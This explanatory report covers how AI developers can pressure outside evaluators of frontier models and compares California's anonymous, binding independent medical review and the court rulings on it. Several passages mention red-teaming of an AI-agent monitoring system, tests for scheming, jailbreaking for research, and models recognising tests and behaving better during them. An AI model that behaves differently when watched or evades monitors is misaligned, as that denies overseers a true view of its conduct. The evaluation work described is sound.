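# Protecting third-party evaluators of frontier AI models from developer pressure

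## Who evaluates frontier AI models, and how developers can put pressure on them

A third-party evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or examines its safety practices. Here, a developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Developers also test their own models, but they have reasons to judge them favourably, so governments, customers and many researchers want outside evaluations too.

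In the simplest evaluations, the evaluator sends the model questions or whole tasks through an external interface, much as a paying customer would, and analyses the responses. According to NPR's autumn 2026 report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, some of these tests measure what a system can do, in hacking or biology for instance, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. A developer that learns its model is good at hacking can postpone the release or train the model to refuse certain requests.

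Other evaluators review a developer's risk report instead of testing the model. In the report, the developer describes the dangers it sees in its systems and argues that it has them under control, and the evaluators say whether the evidence supports that argument. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems, does both kinds of work. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from June 2026 and a review, from May, of the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report. In March METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

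Buck, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research who posts under his first name, calls the testing "fact generation" and the reviewing "evidence analysis", and doubts that one organisation needs to do both. He also suspects that, in the period of greatest risk, outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts that a risk analysis needs, and that companies should report the rest. The developer would then supply most of the facts behind any safety judgement, meaning a conclusion about whether an AI system, or a developer's handling of it, keeps the risk of serious harm acceptably low.

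*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes three functions for outside evaluators. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by re-running its key tests, examining whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of general microbiology, or tracing the reasoning from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. Robustness means applying methods the developer did not use, including deliberate attacks on its safeguards. Supplementation means lending the developer specialists or extra staff. A specialist who supplements an internal team is close to an ordinary contractor, and few people expect contractors to publish assessments of their clients. But confirmation and robustness testing are of little use unless the evaluator can report that the developer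 got something wrong.

### The size of the field

Most of the specialist evaluators are nonprofits. Besides METR, those often named are Apollo Research, known for testing whether models scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing to comply); Transluce, a research nonprofit; and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Governments also run institutes. The US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and that November it and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model (FedScoop, *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*). The remaining evaluators are commercial firms, such as Scale AI, which mainly sells training data for AI. The US institute authorised it in February 2025 to test models on the institute's behalf.

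The field of third-party evaluation is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, which became a separate organisation in December 2023, had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* later profiled it. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. This is a steep rise, though the two figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. The companies that develop the models belong to what CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) calls a multitrillion-dollar industry.

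Demand for evaluators has jumped. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. As CNBC points out, the pledge doesn't specify how these outsiders would be funded, what access they would get or to whom they would report. A developer's leverage over its evaluators comes from these terms.

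### Seven channels of pressure

Developer pressure here means any use of a developer's control over selection, pay, access, time, publication, staff or legal exposure that could bias an evaluator's conclusions. It doesn't require bad intent, because a launch date that cuts a test short can distort the result as much as a hostile phone call.

Developers' control over evaluations starts with the choice of evaluator. In the Frontier Model Forum's description, developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield useful results, and the developer judges what those are. A company can therefore choose an evaluator it expects to be lenient, or not invite back one that was strict. Anthropic itself chose the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026 for an embedded assessment, in which outsiders have nearly the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee.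 *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with contributors from evaluation groups, universities and policy institutes, calls for standardised terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

The party that chooses a reviewer usually pays it too. Under the client-pays model, that party is the one under review, and an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how this affects their reports. AI evaluators have different policies on payment. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research asks its clients to pay a fair market price, refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and removes staff with a financial interest in a company from work on that company. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies, and declines gifts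 from employees of frontier developers. It does accept a large volume of free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models.

Apollo's policy still leaves it with an incentive to keep its clients. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on regular contracts from one AI company. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books. Under METR's policy, developers pay no fee but still provide tokens. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of evaluation projects in Africa, counts a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, but a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

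Access to models and information gives a developer finer control than money does, because the developer can grant it in degrees. An evaluator may have access only to a model's answers, or also to its inner workings, its training records and the people who built it. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-step scale of assurance, from lower steps where the auditor relies on what the company says to a highest step where the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice on the lowest step and consider the top two not yet feasible. The terms of access can also be loose. In a statement about its early arrangements, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots and said that it did not yet have formal access commitments.

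Withheld information also makes it hard to score developers fairly, as Buck explains. An evaluator can mark a developer down for secrecy, but then it looks uninformed, and the company's staff, who know more, will say so. If it uses its best guess instead, it rewards any company whose hidden facts are worse than the guess. Buck's example is AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on safety. It rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then called the rating less credible.

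The clearest figures on how developers can put pressure on evaluators concern time. In a statement that NPR examined, SecureBio disclosed that it had agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release and cut the scope of its work to fit, but then got only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, said outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. A short test can miss a dangerous ability, leaving the developer with an outside evaluation that found no sign of it.

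Editorial control is the power to decide what a published evaluation report says. A redaction right is narrower and lets the developer remove only specified kinds of confidential information before publication. Some redaction is reasonable, since a full account of how testers broke a safeguard would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public versions provided that boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the complete text. They object that developers now grant access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Scale AI's arrangement with the American government gave companies even more control. FedScoop reported that a company could have its model tested and then choose whether to share the results with the government institutes at all.

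Developers can also affect people's careers and an evaluator's other business. NPR reports that Accenture already works with a different part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to large firms, and that neither company's press release on the embedded assessment addressed the possible conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie add that an individual assessor may hold shares in an AI company from an earlier job there, or hope to work for one later. Developers can also dismiss employees who talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people around the start of October 2026, and two of them believe the reason was their communication with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputes this and cites breaches of its rules on sensitive information.

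Researchers whom no developer invited face the greatest legal risk. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, cites a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Their terms of service barred much of it. For example, testing whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could assist an attack on national security would require jailbreaking the model (getting it to ignore its own rules), which the terms forbade. Anyone who went ahead risked a ban or a lawsuit, and the brief describes companies suspending researchers who had reported flaws. A ban can end a project, because researchers need an account to use the models. Invited evaluators also face legal risk, because they work under confidentiality agreements that a developer could try to enforce against a report it dislikes.

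The brief proposes a safe harbour, a commitment by developers not to sue good-faith testers (the legal part) or ban their accounts (the technical part). People who look for flaws in ordinary software already have similar protection through voluntary company promises, established disclosure practices and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour for AI testing, and speakers at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* renewed the call.

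In the 2026 literature, the safe harbour is still a proposal. Brundage and colleagues list it among their next steps for policymakers and developers, in a form that would protect only those who follow established good practice and would avoid a gap in liability. Adan and colleagues, writing later that year, still refer to calls for one. Individual developers may have relaxed their terms since the seven-company review, so its findings are best read as describing the position up to early 2025.

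### Pressure without a threat

An evaluator that wants to test a developer's next model before release depends on that developer for access. If its results would fairly support either a harsh or a mild description, it has a reason to choose the mild one, even if nobody at the developer asks it to. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about researchers who depend on industry resources, describe this as implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shared a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff.

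The limits of current testing methods make it easier to soften findings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test, and evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. Almost any report therefore needs caveats to be honest, but they are also the easiest place to put a finding that a developer would prefer not to read.

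Nobody knows how often evaluators soften their findings. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a writer connected with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, even when they claim to be. Some evaluators have nevertheless published unwelcome findings. METR reported the holes it found in Anthropic's monitoring, and SecureBio disclosed how many days it was given for its evaluation. These examples don't show whether other findings were softened, and because most contracts are private, readers of a reassuring report cannot tell whether the evaluator found few problems or understated them.

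Evaluators vary in how much they depend on developers, which helps somewhat. Buck says that Redwood relies little on official relationships with developers and that losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Losing such relationships would be far more serious for an evaluator whose main work is testing unreleased models.

### Five design questions

How much an evaluator has to lose depends partly on rules that can be changed. Any system of outside review has to settle five questions. Whatever the answers, it also needs separate provisions for access, time and legal protection, because even an anonymous evaluator with a secure income cannot judge evidence that a developer withholds.

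1. Who chooses the evaluator? For frontier models it is usually the developer. A regulator, an independent body or a random draw could do it instead.
2. Who pays? The money can come from the developer under review, from donors, from taxpayers or from a fund to which all developers contribute.
3. Who knows the evaluator's identity? AI evaluators generally work and publish under their own names. A developer that does not know who wrote a report will find it harder to reward or punish the author.
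4. Who decides? An evaluator of AI normally gives advice or publishes an opinion, and the developer makes the decision about release. The alternative is a binding determination, which the parties must follow.
5. Who can overturn the decision? A broad right of appeal lets the losing side argue the expert question again before someone new. A limited appeal allows a challenge only on listed grounds, such as fraud or a conflict of interest, and leaves the expert judgement alone.

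## California's independent medical review: how anonymous, binding review works

California has settled all five questions for disputes in which an employer's insurer refuses to pay for an injured worker's treatment. Under independent medical review (IMR), an outside physician decides whether the treatment is medically necessary. Neither side learns the physician's name, and both must accept the decision. The state legislature created IMR in 2012, and it began in January 2013. *Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes* (Young and Bullis, 2026) reports that administrative law judges decided these disputes before then. Young and Bullis write for the California Workers' Compensation Institute, a research body for insurers and employers, and that affiliation matters when they interpret the results.

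California also runs an older version of IMR for members of health plans. Its rules are similar, but its results are very different.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a warehouse worker injures her back and her physician asks the claims administrator to approve a spinal injection. The claims administrator is the insurer or another firm that handles claims for the employer. It can put the request through utilization review, the payer's own check on whether a treatment is necessary. A claims examiner without medical training may approve the injection, but only a physician may refuse the request or approve only part of it. Suppose the reviewing physician refuses it.

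The worker receives a one-page application form and an addressed envelope with the refusal. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 4610.5* gives her 30 days to request an independent medical review (IMR), or 10 if the dispute concerns a drug covered by the state's formulary (its list of drugs and the rules for prescribing them). IMR is the only way to contest the refusal on medical grounds, so the refusal stands if she misses the deadline. The period does not begin until the employer has sent her the proper notice. Her physician may help with the application and argue her case.

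The application goes to Maximus Federal Services, a private company that has held the state contract since the programme began and will hold it until at least September 2027, according to the California Division of Workers' Compensation's *2025 Independent Medical Review (IMR) Report* (2025). Maximus first checks whether the application is eligible. It rejected about 16,000 applications in 2024, some because they were late or unsigned. In more than half of the rejected applications, the claims administrator had refused the treatment only conditionally, because it had asked for more information, such as a test result, and received none. Conditional refusals never reach an independent physician. The review also has to wait if the employer denies liability for some other reason, such as that the injury did not happen at work.

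If the application is eligible, the employer has 10 days from the notice of assignment to hand over the file, which includes the relevant medical records, whatever the utilization review physician relied on, and any statement explaining the refusal. The worker and her physician get copies of the material the refusal was based on and can submit their own evidence. The law forbids employers to delay the process and imposes administrative penalties on those that do.

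Some employers may still fail to send the records. In that case, a state regulation, amended effective April 2026, lets the reviewer decide from the summary of records in the utilization review decision together with documents from the worker or her physician (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Independent Medical Review*). The reviewer may not decide from the utilization review decision alone. An employer therefore gains little by withholding the file, as long as the worker or her physician sends documents.

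The reviewer works only from documents and never examines the worker. If the file has gaps, the reviewer can ask either side for more, and everyone receives a copy of the question and the answer. The written determination must set out the worker's condition, the documents reviewed, the scientific evidence and the clinical reasons, and must conclude either that the injection is medically necessary or that it is not.

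Maximus must issue the determination within 30 days of receiving the application and supporting documents. The limit is three days when the worker's health is in serious and imminent danger, and five working days for disputes about drugs on the state list. If the reviewer approves the injection, the employer has five working days to authorise it and risks a penalty of up to $5,000 for each day of delay. The employer can also end the review at any point by authorising the treatment.

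### Who reviews, and by what standard

The state chooses the review organisation, Maximus, and Maximus chooses the physician. Employers bear the whole cost, since claims administrators pay Maximus directly, at rates the state sets for each case. An insurer that keeps losing cases still has to pay and cannot switch to a more lenient reviewer. Maximus does have to please the state to keep its contract, but the state is not normally a party to the dispute.

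To keep review organisations independent, section 139.5 of the Labor Code, as published in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), bars workers' compensation insurers, claims administrators and their trade associations from owning or controlling them. A review organisation may not share directors, officers or employees with an insurer. It must also tell the state who its larger shareholders and creditors are, what share of its revenue comes from expert reviews, and which insurers it does review work for.

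A second set of rules, applied case by case, bars the organisation and the reviewer from having a material professional, family or financial tie to the employer, the insurer, the worker, the physician who requested the treatment, the institution that would provide it, or the company that developed it. A financial tie is material when it exceeds 5 percent of annual revenue or income, not counting the fee for the review itself. A reviewer could therefore earn 4 percent of their income from an insurer and still judge that insurer's refusals, unless the state had set a stricter standard.

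Reviewers must hold an unrestricted licence in a US state, have no disciplinary record and know the condition and the proposed treatment. Medical doctors also need certification in a relevant specialty. In 2024 California-licensed reviewers decided 81% of cases, down from 87% in 2022, and specialists in occupational medicine decided more than a third. The law also protects reviewers from lawsuits over what they report if they act without malice, make a reasonable effort to establish the facts and reasonably believe that the facts justify what they say.

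The parties receive a description of the reviewer's qualifications but not the reviewer's name. Section 4610.6 of the Labor Code (January 2025 version, on FindLaw) requires the review organisation to keep reviewers' names confidential in all communications with anyone outside it. As worded, this includes communications with the state official in whose name the decision is issued.

Reviewers do not decide by their own idea of good medicine. The law defines necessary treatment as treatment "reasonably required to cure or relieve" the effects of the injury, and then lists six standards for judging it:

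1. the state's own treatment guidelines, including the drug formulary;
2. peer-reviewed scientific and medical evidence on whether the treatment works;
3. nationally recognised professional standards;
4. expert opinion;
5. generally accepted standards of medical practice;
6. treatments likely to benefit a patient for whose condition other treatments do not work.

The state's Medical Treatment Utilization Schedule, a set of evidence-based guidelines, governs how reviewers apply this list. Reviewers start with the schedule's guidelines. If these do not cover the condition or treatment, reviewers search for other evidence in the order the regulations prescribe. Utilization review physicians use the same schedule, although they may also use other nationally accepted guidelines. The two physicians in the warehouse worker's case therefore answer nearly the same question using nearly the same guidelines.

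One reviewer normally decides alone. Maximus may use more only if the case is too complex for one person and the administrative director, who heads the Division of Workers' Compensation, approves in writing. The majority then decides, and the parties receive each reviewer's separate analysis. If the reviewers split evenly, the worker gets the treatment, though this rule can seldom matter because most cases have a single reviewer.

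### How a private opinion becomes an official decision

A physician working for Maximus holds no public office, and the physician's opinion would be only advice on its own. Section 4610.6 gives it legal force by providing that the organisation's determination "shall be deemed" to be the determination of the administrative director. The director does not study the file or approve the result. The determination takes effect as the director's own when Maximus issues it, and it binds all parties.

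This device also shapes what happens afterwards. A worker who wants to overturn the decision appeals against a determination of the administrative director, so the unnamed physician does not have to defend it. The appeal goes to the workers' compensation appeals board, and she must file it within 30 days of the mailing of the decision. The board has to presume that the determination is correct. It may set the determination aside only on clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the usual civil test of what is more likely than not, and only on one or more of five grounds:

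1. The administrative director acted without powers or in excess of them.
2. Someone procured the determination by fraud.
3. The reviewer had a material conflict of interest that violates section 139.5.
4. The determination resulted from bias on the basis of race, colour, national origin, ethnic group identification, religion, age, sex, sexual orientation or disability.
5. The determination resulted from a plainly erroneous finding of fact, express or implied. The mistake must be a matter of ordinary knowledge, based on the information submitted for the review, and not something subject to expert opinion.

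Only the last ground concerns the substance of the decision, and it is narrow. If the reviewer wrote that the warehouse worker had never tried physical therapy, and her file records twelve sessions, she could appeal because anyone who can read the file can see the error. She could not appeal on the ground that twelve sessions should have been enough to justify an injection, since that is a question for experts. The conflict-of-interest ground is hard to use because she would have to prove a disqualifying tie without knowing who the reviewer was. Injured workers have challenged these limits as unconstitutional.

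A successful appeal returns the case to the administrative director, who must send it to a different review organisation or, if none is available, to a different reviewer in the same one. Maximus is currently the only contractor, so the new reviewer would be another Maximus physician. Judges can find that a review was corrupt or careless, but no workers' compensation judge, appeals board or higher court may make a finding of medical necessity that contradicts the review organisation's.

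Employers have fewer rights than workers at the start of this process. Except for providers of emergency treatment, only workers can request a review, and only when utilization review has refused or reduced treatment. An employer cannot seek independent review if the claims administrator approves the injection, or reopen the medical question if a reviewer overrules a refusal. But the statute mentions an "aggrieved employer", so an employer that loses a review can appeal on the same five grounds as a worker, with the same presumption against it.

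### The version for health plans

California's health-plan version is for people with ordinary health coverage. Members normally have to complain to their plan first, and may apply for IMR if the plan upholds its refusal or doesn't resolve the complaint within 30 days. Reviewers again have 30 days, or three in urgent cases, but there is no separate five-day limit for drug disputes. If the reviewers split evenly, the decision favors the patient here too.

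Reviewers' names are less protected in health-plan reviews than in workers' compensation reviews. Section 1374.33 of the Health and Safety Code, in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), also requires the review organisation to keep reviewers' names confidential, except when a reviewer is called to testify or a court orders disclosure. Health-plan reviewers therefore know that a lawsuit could reveal their names. The workers' compensation statute has no such exception.

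In workers' compensation, the determination becomes the official's by operation of law. In health plan review, the director of the California Department of Managed Health Care "shall immediately adopt" the determination and issue a written decision. The director has no more room to disagree than in workers' compensation, but the adoption is a separate official act. The decision binds the plan, whereas the workers' compensation determination binds all parties. The department's *2024 Annual Report* records a $690,000 fine on Anthem Blue Cross for late payment after IMR decisions.

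The health-plan law also requires the department to publish every decision in a searchable database. Each entry omits the parties' names but includes the patient's diagnosis, the reviewer's credentials, the criteria used and a detailed summary of the case. The California Department of Managed Health Care's open dataset, *Independent Medical Review (IMR) Determinations, Trend*, goes back to January 2001. The workers' compensation statute makes publication optional, but the division posts redacted decisions on its website.

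### Volume, speed and results

Maximus received 201,037 applications for workers' compensation IMR in 2025 and issued 152,351 determination letters, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *DIR, DWC releases Independent Medical Review (IMR) report for 2025* (2026). Decisions took six to seven days on average once Maximus had all the medical records. In Young and Bullis's data, the median time from application to decision was 30 days, so most of the wait is for paperwork. Only 43 of the 141,621 standard decisions in 2024 missed the legal deadline.

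Reviewers rarely decide in the worker's favor. They overturned 10.2% of refusals in 2025, down from 12.7% in 2024. The rate was between 7.2% and 12.7% in every year from 2015 to 2024.

Among health plans the pattern is reversed. The department resolved 3,477 reviews in 2024. Reviewers overturned the plan's refusal in 51% of them and upheld it in 27%. In the other 22%, the plan withdrew its refusal after the member applied for review, so members got the treatment in 73% of all cases. Reviewers overturned about 65% of the refusals they decided.

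| | Workers' compensation | Health plans |
|---|---|---|
| Latest full year | 2025 | 2024 |
| Volume | 152,351 determination letters | 3,477 reviews resolved |
| Refusals upheld by reviewers | 89.8% | 27% |
| Refusals overturned by reviewers | 10.2% | 51% |
| Reversed by the payer after the application | not part of these figures | 22% |
| Reviewers' names | confidential | confidential, except for testimony and court orders |

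Workers' compensation reviewers and health-plan reviewers see different cases, so their different results don't by themselves show that the first group favours insurers or the second favours patients. An injured worker who misses the 30-day limit loses the right to contest the refusal, and Young and Bullis report that in the early years some lawyers responded by sending in virtually every refusal. Disputes are also concentrated among a few physicians. In 2025, the 81 physicians with the most disputes, the top 1%, accounted for 42% of the total. If a few physicians keep requesting treatments that the guidelines don't support, reviewers will keep upholding the refusals. About one dispute in eight was over a reduction, such as fewer visits or refills, rather than an outright refusal.

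By contrast, few health-plan members get as far as a review. The department oversees plans with more than 30 million members, and those who persist through their plan's complaints process may well have stronger cases than average. Nobody can check this properly, because plans did not have to report how many treatments they refused. The California Assembly Committee on Health's *SB 363* (2025) notes this gap in its analysis of a bill that would require such reporting. Health-plan reviewers also have no state treatment schedule to start from, and may rely on any of five broad criteria, such as expert opinion or accepted practice.

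Even within workers' compensation, outcomes vary by type of treatment. In 2024 reviewers overturned 2.5% of refusals of muscle relaxants but 27.3% of refusals of antidepressants. Young and Bullis found that the share of opioid refusals upheld rose from 88.0% in 2015 to 95.3% in 2025, a period in which the state adopted opioid guidelines and the drug formulary. These differences fit better with reviewers applying written guidance where it is specific, and using more of their own judgement where it is not, than with reviewers simply approving whatever the insurer decided. However, a change in what physicians request could produce the same pattern.

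Each side in these disputes interprets the totals in its own favour. Young and Bullis say the workers' compensation figures confirm "the accuracy of UR [utilization review] determinations in nearly 90% of cases". Children Now, a campaign group, takes the high overturn rate in health plans as a sign that much of the refused care was necessary. It sponsored SB 363, which would have fined plans that lost more than half of their reviews. Both conclusions about insurers' accuracy depend on the reviewer's decision being correct. Associations of health insurers reject that assumption, arguing that equally qualified clinicians often reach different but valid conclusions about the same patient.

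An uphold rate can't establish how accurate the reviewers are. If utilization review physicians were right in 90 of every 100 disputed refusals, perfect reviewers would uphold 90. If the physicians were right in only 75, reviewers who upheld all of those and missed 15 of the 25 mistakes would also uphold 90. The official figures would look the same, but in the second case 15 patients would have wrongly gone without treatment.

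Telling these cases apart would require giving a sample of old files to new physicians who did not know the first result, and measuring how often they agreed. The official reports contain no such test. They do break outcomes down by region, and the division calls the results consistent. In the last quarter of 2024, reviewers upheld refusals in full in 83.7% to 87.6% of cases, depending on the region. But a regional comparison would not reveal a bias that all reviewers shared, or a few unusually harsh reviewers whose cases came from all over the state.

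Anonymity makes the second problem harder for outsiders to detect. Researchers can use the published decisions to compare treatments, diagnoses and specialties, but without names, or at least a code for each reviewer, they cannot check whether one physician's record across hundreds of cases is unusual. The public therefore depends largely on the review organisation, which selects the reviewers, for evidence about them as individuals. The organisation can track each reviewer's record, and section 139.5 requires it to monitor the quality of its reviews on an ongoing basis.

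## The court cases on secret reviewers and narrow appeals

Three injured workers have asked the California Court of Appeal to end the secrecy around reviewers or widen the right of appeal. All three relied on due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away something a person has a right to. The court rejected that argument in 2015, 2017 and 2018. But the first worker won a smaller point, which shows that judges can correct some errors in a review without knowing who wrote it.

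### Stevens: questioning an unnamed reviewer

Frances Stevens broke her foot in 1997 while working as a magazine editor. She developed a chronic pain condition in both feet, needed a wheelchair and became severely depressed. In 2013 a judge found her permanently and totally disabled. That July her physician requested four medications, mainly for pain, and a home health aide for 40 hours a week to help her bathe, dress, move about and prepare meals.

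According to the California Court of Appeal's *Stevens v. Workers' Compensation Appeals Board* (2015), three physicians considered the request in turn. The first two did utilization review for the insurer, gave their names and certified that they had no material conflict of interest. The first refused everything, and the second, who reconsidered only the medications, agreed. The third, the independent reviewer, also refused everything. Stevens learned only this reviewer's qualifications, such as board certification in pain management and a California licence. The reviewer refused the aide based on a state guideline under which help with bathing, dressing and using the bathroom is not medical treatment "when this is the only care needed".

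Stevens argued that due process entitled her to know who the reviewer was and to cross-examine them. The judges replied that reviewers are decision makers, not the worker's adversaries, and said they knew of no legal authority for a right to cross-examine a decision maker. An earlier ruling had let welfare recipients question the caseworkers who stopped their benefits, but those caseworkers had made the initial decision, and recipients had no other way to learn the reasons for it. Injured workers, by contrast, get detailed written reasons and several chances to answer them.

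This reply deals with cross-examination better than with anonymity. The parties to a lawsuit cannot cross-examine the judge either, but they know who the judge is and can object to one with a stake in the outcome. Stevens similarly argued that the law lets a worker appeal on the ground that the reviewer had a conflict of interest, and that secrecy makes this right meaningless. The judges conceded in a footnote that secrecy makes such a challenge "more difficult", but answered that workers can still find out how the review organisation recruits its reviewers, matches them to cases and enforces its conflict rules.

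She also objected that the appeal was too narrow to be meaningful. The judges doubted that due process requires any appeal from a government decision, and pointed out that the independent review already reviews an earlier refusal. They also thought the remaining grounds for appeal were considerable, because they cover legal questions as well as plain mistakes of fact.

Her last complaint was that the review had taken more than seven months, when the legal limit was 30 days. The statute provided no way to enforce the limit. The judges held that missing this kind of deadline does not normally invalidate the decision, and noted that Stevens had not tried to insist on the deadline at the time.

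Judges base these answers on a balancing test from federal law. To decide how much procedure is enough, they weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision, the likely value of extra safeguards and the government's own interest. In *Stevens*, the judges considered the risk of error low because a refusal must pass through several layers of review and the worker can submit evidence during that process.

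### What Stevens won

The ruling on the home aide casts some doubt on that reasoning. The appeals board had found the reviewer's statement about personal care puzzling but believed it had no power to act. The Court of Appeal disagreed. The judges said that whether the guidelines allow an aide for someone who needs help only with bathing and dressing is a question of interpretation, and that the state had no authority to adopt a refusal that misreads the guidelines. They sent this part of the case back to the board.

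In May 2017, in *Stevens v. Outspoken Enterprises, Inc*, the Workers' Compensation Appeals Board went further and found the guideline itself unlawful. California courts had long accepted that personal care and housekeeping can count as treatment for an injury. But the insurer's physician, and then the independent physician reviewer, had both treated such help as non-medical when they considered the aide. The second review did not catch the mistake because it started from the same premise as the first. Extra layers of review reduce the risk of error only to the extent that the reviewers can make different mistakes.

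Even then, the board could not give Stevens an aide, because it could not decide medical necessity. Workers Comp Zone's *Stevens Case Update* (2017), by an attorney who represents injured workers, quotes the commissioners' view that the evidence of her need "appears to be compelling", but only a new review or the insurer's agreement could get her the aide. In June the board reaffirmed its decision, and on August 1 the insurer petitioned the Court of Appeal. Although Stevens had won the legal argument, she still had no order for care four years after her physician's request.

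Other workers could use the ruling. In a later case, *De Preciado*, the board overturned a refusal of home care for the same reason (LexisNexis, 2019). The state had by then replaced the guideline with one that recognises personal care, so the ruling's more lasting effect is that the board can strike down an unlawful guideline and any review that depends on it.

### Ramirez: a medical dispute presented as a procedural one

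Daniel Ramirez, an office assistant who had injured his lower leg and ankle, had already received approval for at least 24 acupuncture sessions when his physician requested 12 more. The utilization review physician refused because Ramirez had used up the recommended number. The independent reviewer also refused, because Ramirez had shown no functional improvement. Under the state guidelines, functional improvement requires, among other things, that the patient become less dependent on treatment, and Ramirez still needed a session every week.

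Ramirez challenged the first refusal instead of the second. The appeals board had ruled in 2014 that a late utilization review is invalid and that the board may then decide medical necessity itself. Ramirez's review was on time, but he argued that the reviewer had not followed the state guidelines and that this defect was serious enough to make the review invalid too. If he was right, the board could weigh the medical evidence and award the acupuncture.

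In *Ramirez v. Workers' Compensation Appeals Board, State Department of Health Care Services*, Blease (2017), writing for a three-judge panel, held that a judge could not decide whether the first reviewer had correctly applied the acupuncture guideline. A judge can tell from the dates whether a review was late, but checking how the guideline was applied means deciding what it recommends for a patient with this history. That is a question of medical necessity, which the law sends only to the independent reviewer, who must apply the same guidelines afresh and can correct the first reviewer's mistake. Ramirez did not claim that the independent reviewer had used the wrong standard. He had also asked for the independent reviewer's name, to look for bias or a conflict of interest, but the panel followed *Stevens* on secrecy.

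The two rulings are compatible, but the distinction between them is fine. Judges may ask whether a guideline excludes a kind of care altogether, as in *Stevens*, but not whether a particular patient meets its conditions, as in *Ramirez*. A losing party has a strong incentive to describe a disagreement about the patient as one about the guideline, so any system of limited appeals needs judges who are willing to check whether that description is accurate.

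### Zuniga: were there really two reviewers?

Saul Zuniga was taking medications for lasting pain from a shoulder injury at work. In 2013, four of his five prescriptions were refused at utilization review. The independent reviewer restored one and refused the other three. Zuniga appealed, and a judge found that each of the three refusals rested on a plainly erroneous finding of fact. The case therefore had to go to a new reviewer, also from Maximus.

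During that second review, Zuniga asked the board to order disclosure of both reviewers' names, either to the parties or to the judge. He wanted to be sure that the first reviewer was not reviewing the case again. Maximus then issued a second determination, which restored two of the four prescriptions and included a statement that the new reviewer had no association with the original review. Zuniga did not appeal it, but he kept pressing for the names, now also so that he could question the reviewers and look for further grounds for appeal.

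In January 2018, the California Court of Appeal refused the worker's request in *Zuniga v. Workers' Compensation Appeals Board*, finding that the secrecy rule has no exception for a worker whose first review had failed. The court accepted the state's suggestion that the board could instead ask for more detail about the reviewers' backgrounds, or for a declaration under penalty of perjury from a reviewer or an officer of the organisation. It also objected that questioning reviewers to find new grounds of appeal would bring back the litigation the legislature had set out to reduce.

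A sworn declaration is some evidence, since making a false one is a crime. But it would come from inside the organisation whose conduct is in doubt, and the worker could not test it. The refusal also ruled out the milder option in Zuniga's request, in which only the judge would have seen the names. In his case there was some indirect evidence that two people had done the work, because the second review reached a different result and gave different reasons for its refusals. If the second reviewer had agreed with the first, Zuniga would have had only the organisation's word that they were different people.

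The legislature had already considered removing the secrecy rule, in a bill introduced in 2013. The committee analysis, which the California Court of Appeal quotes, recorded a fear that removing the rule would make reviewers less independent. The bill failed, and the rule was still in the January 2025 text of the statute. It applies to a growing number of decisions. Young and Bullis report that volume rose in 2025 for the third year in a row, to its highest level since 2019.

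### The case for secrecy and the case against it

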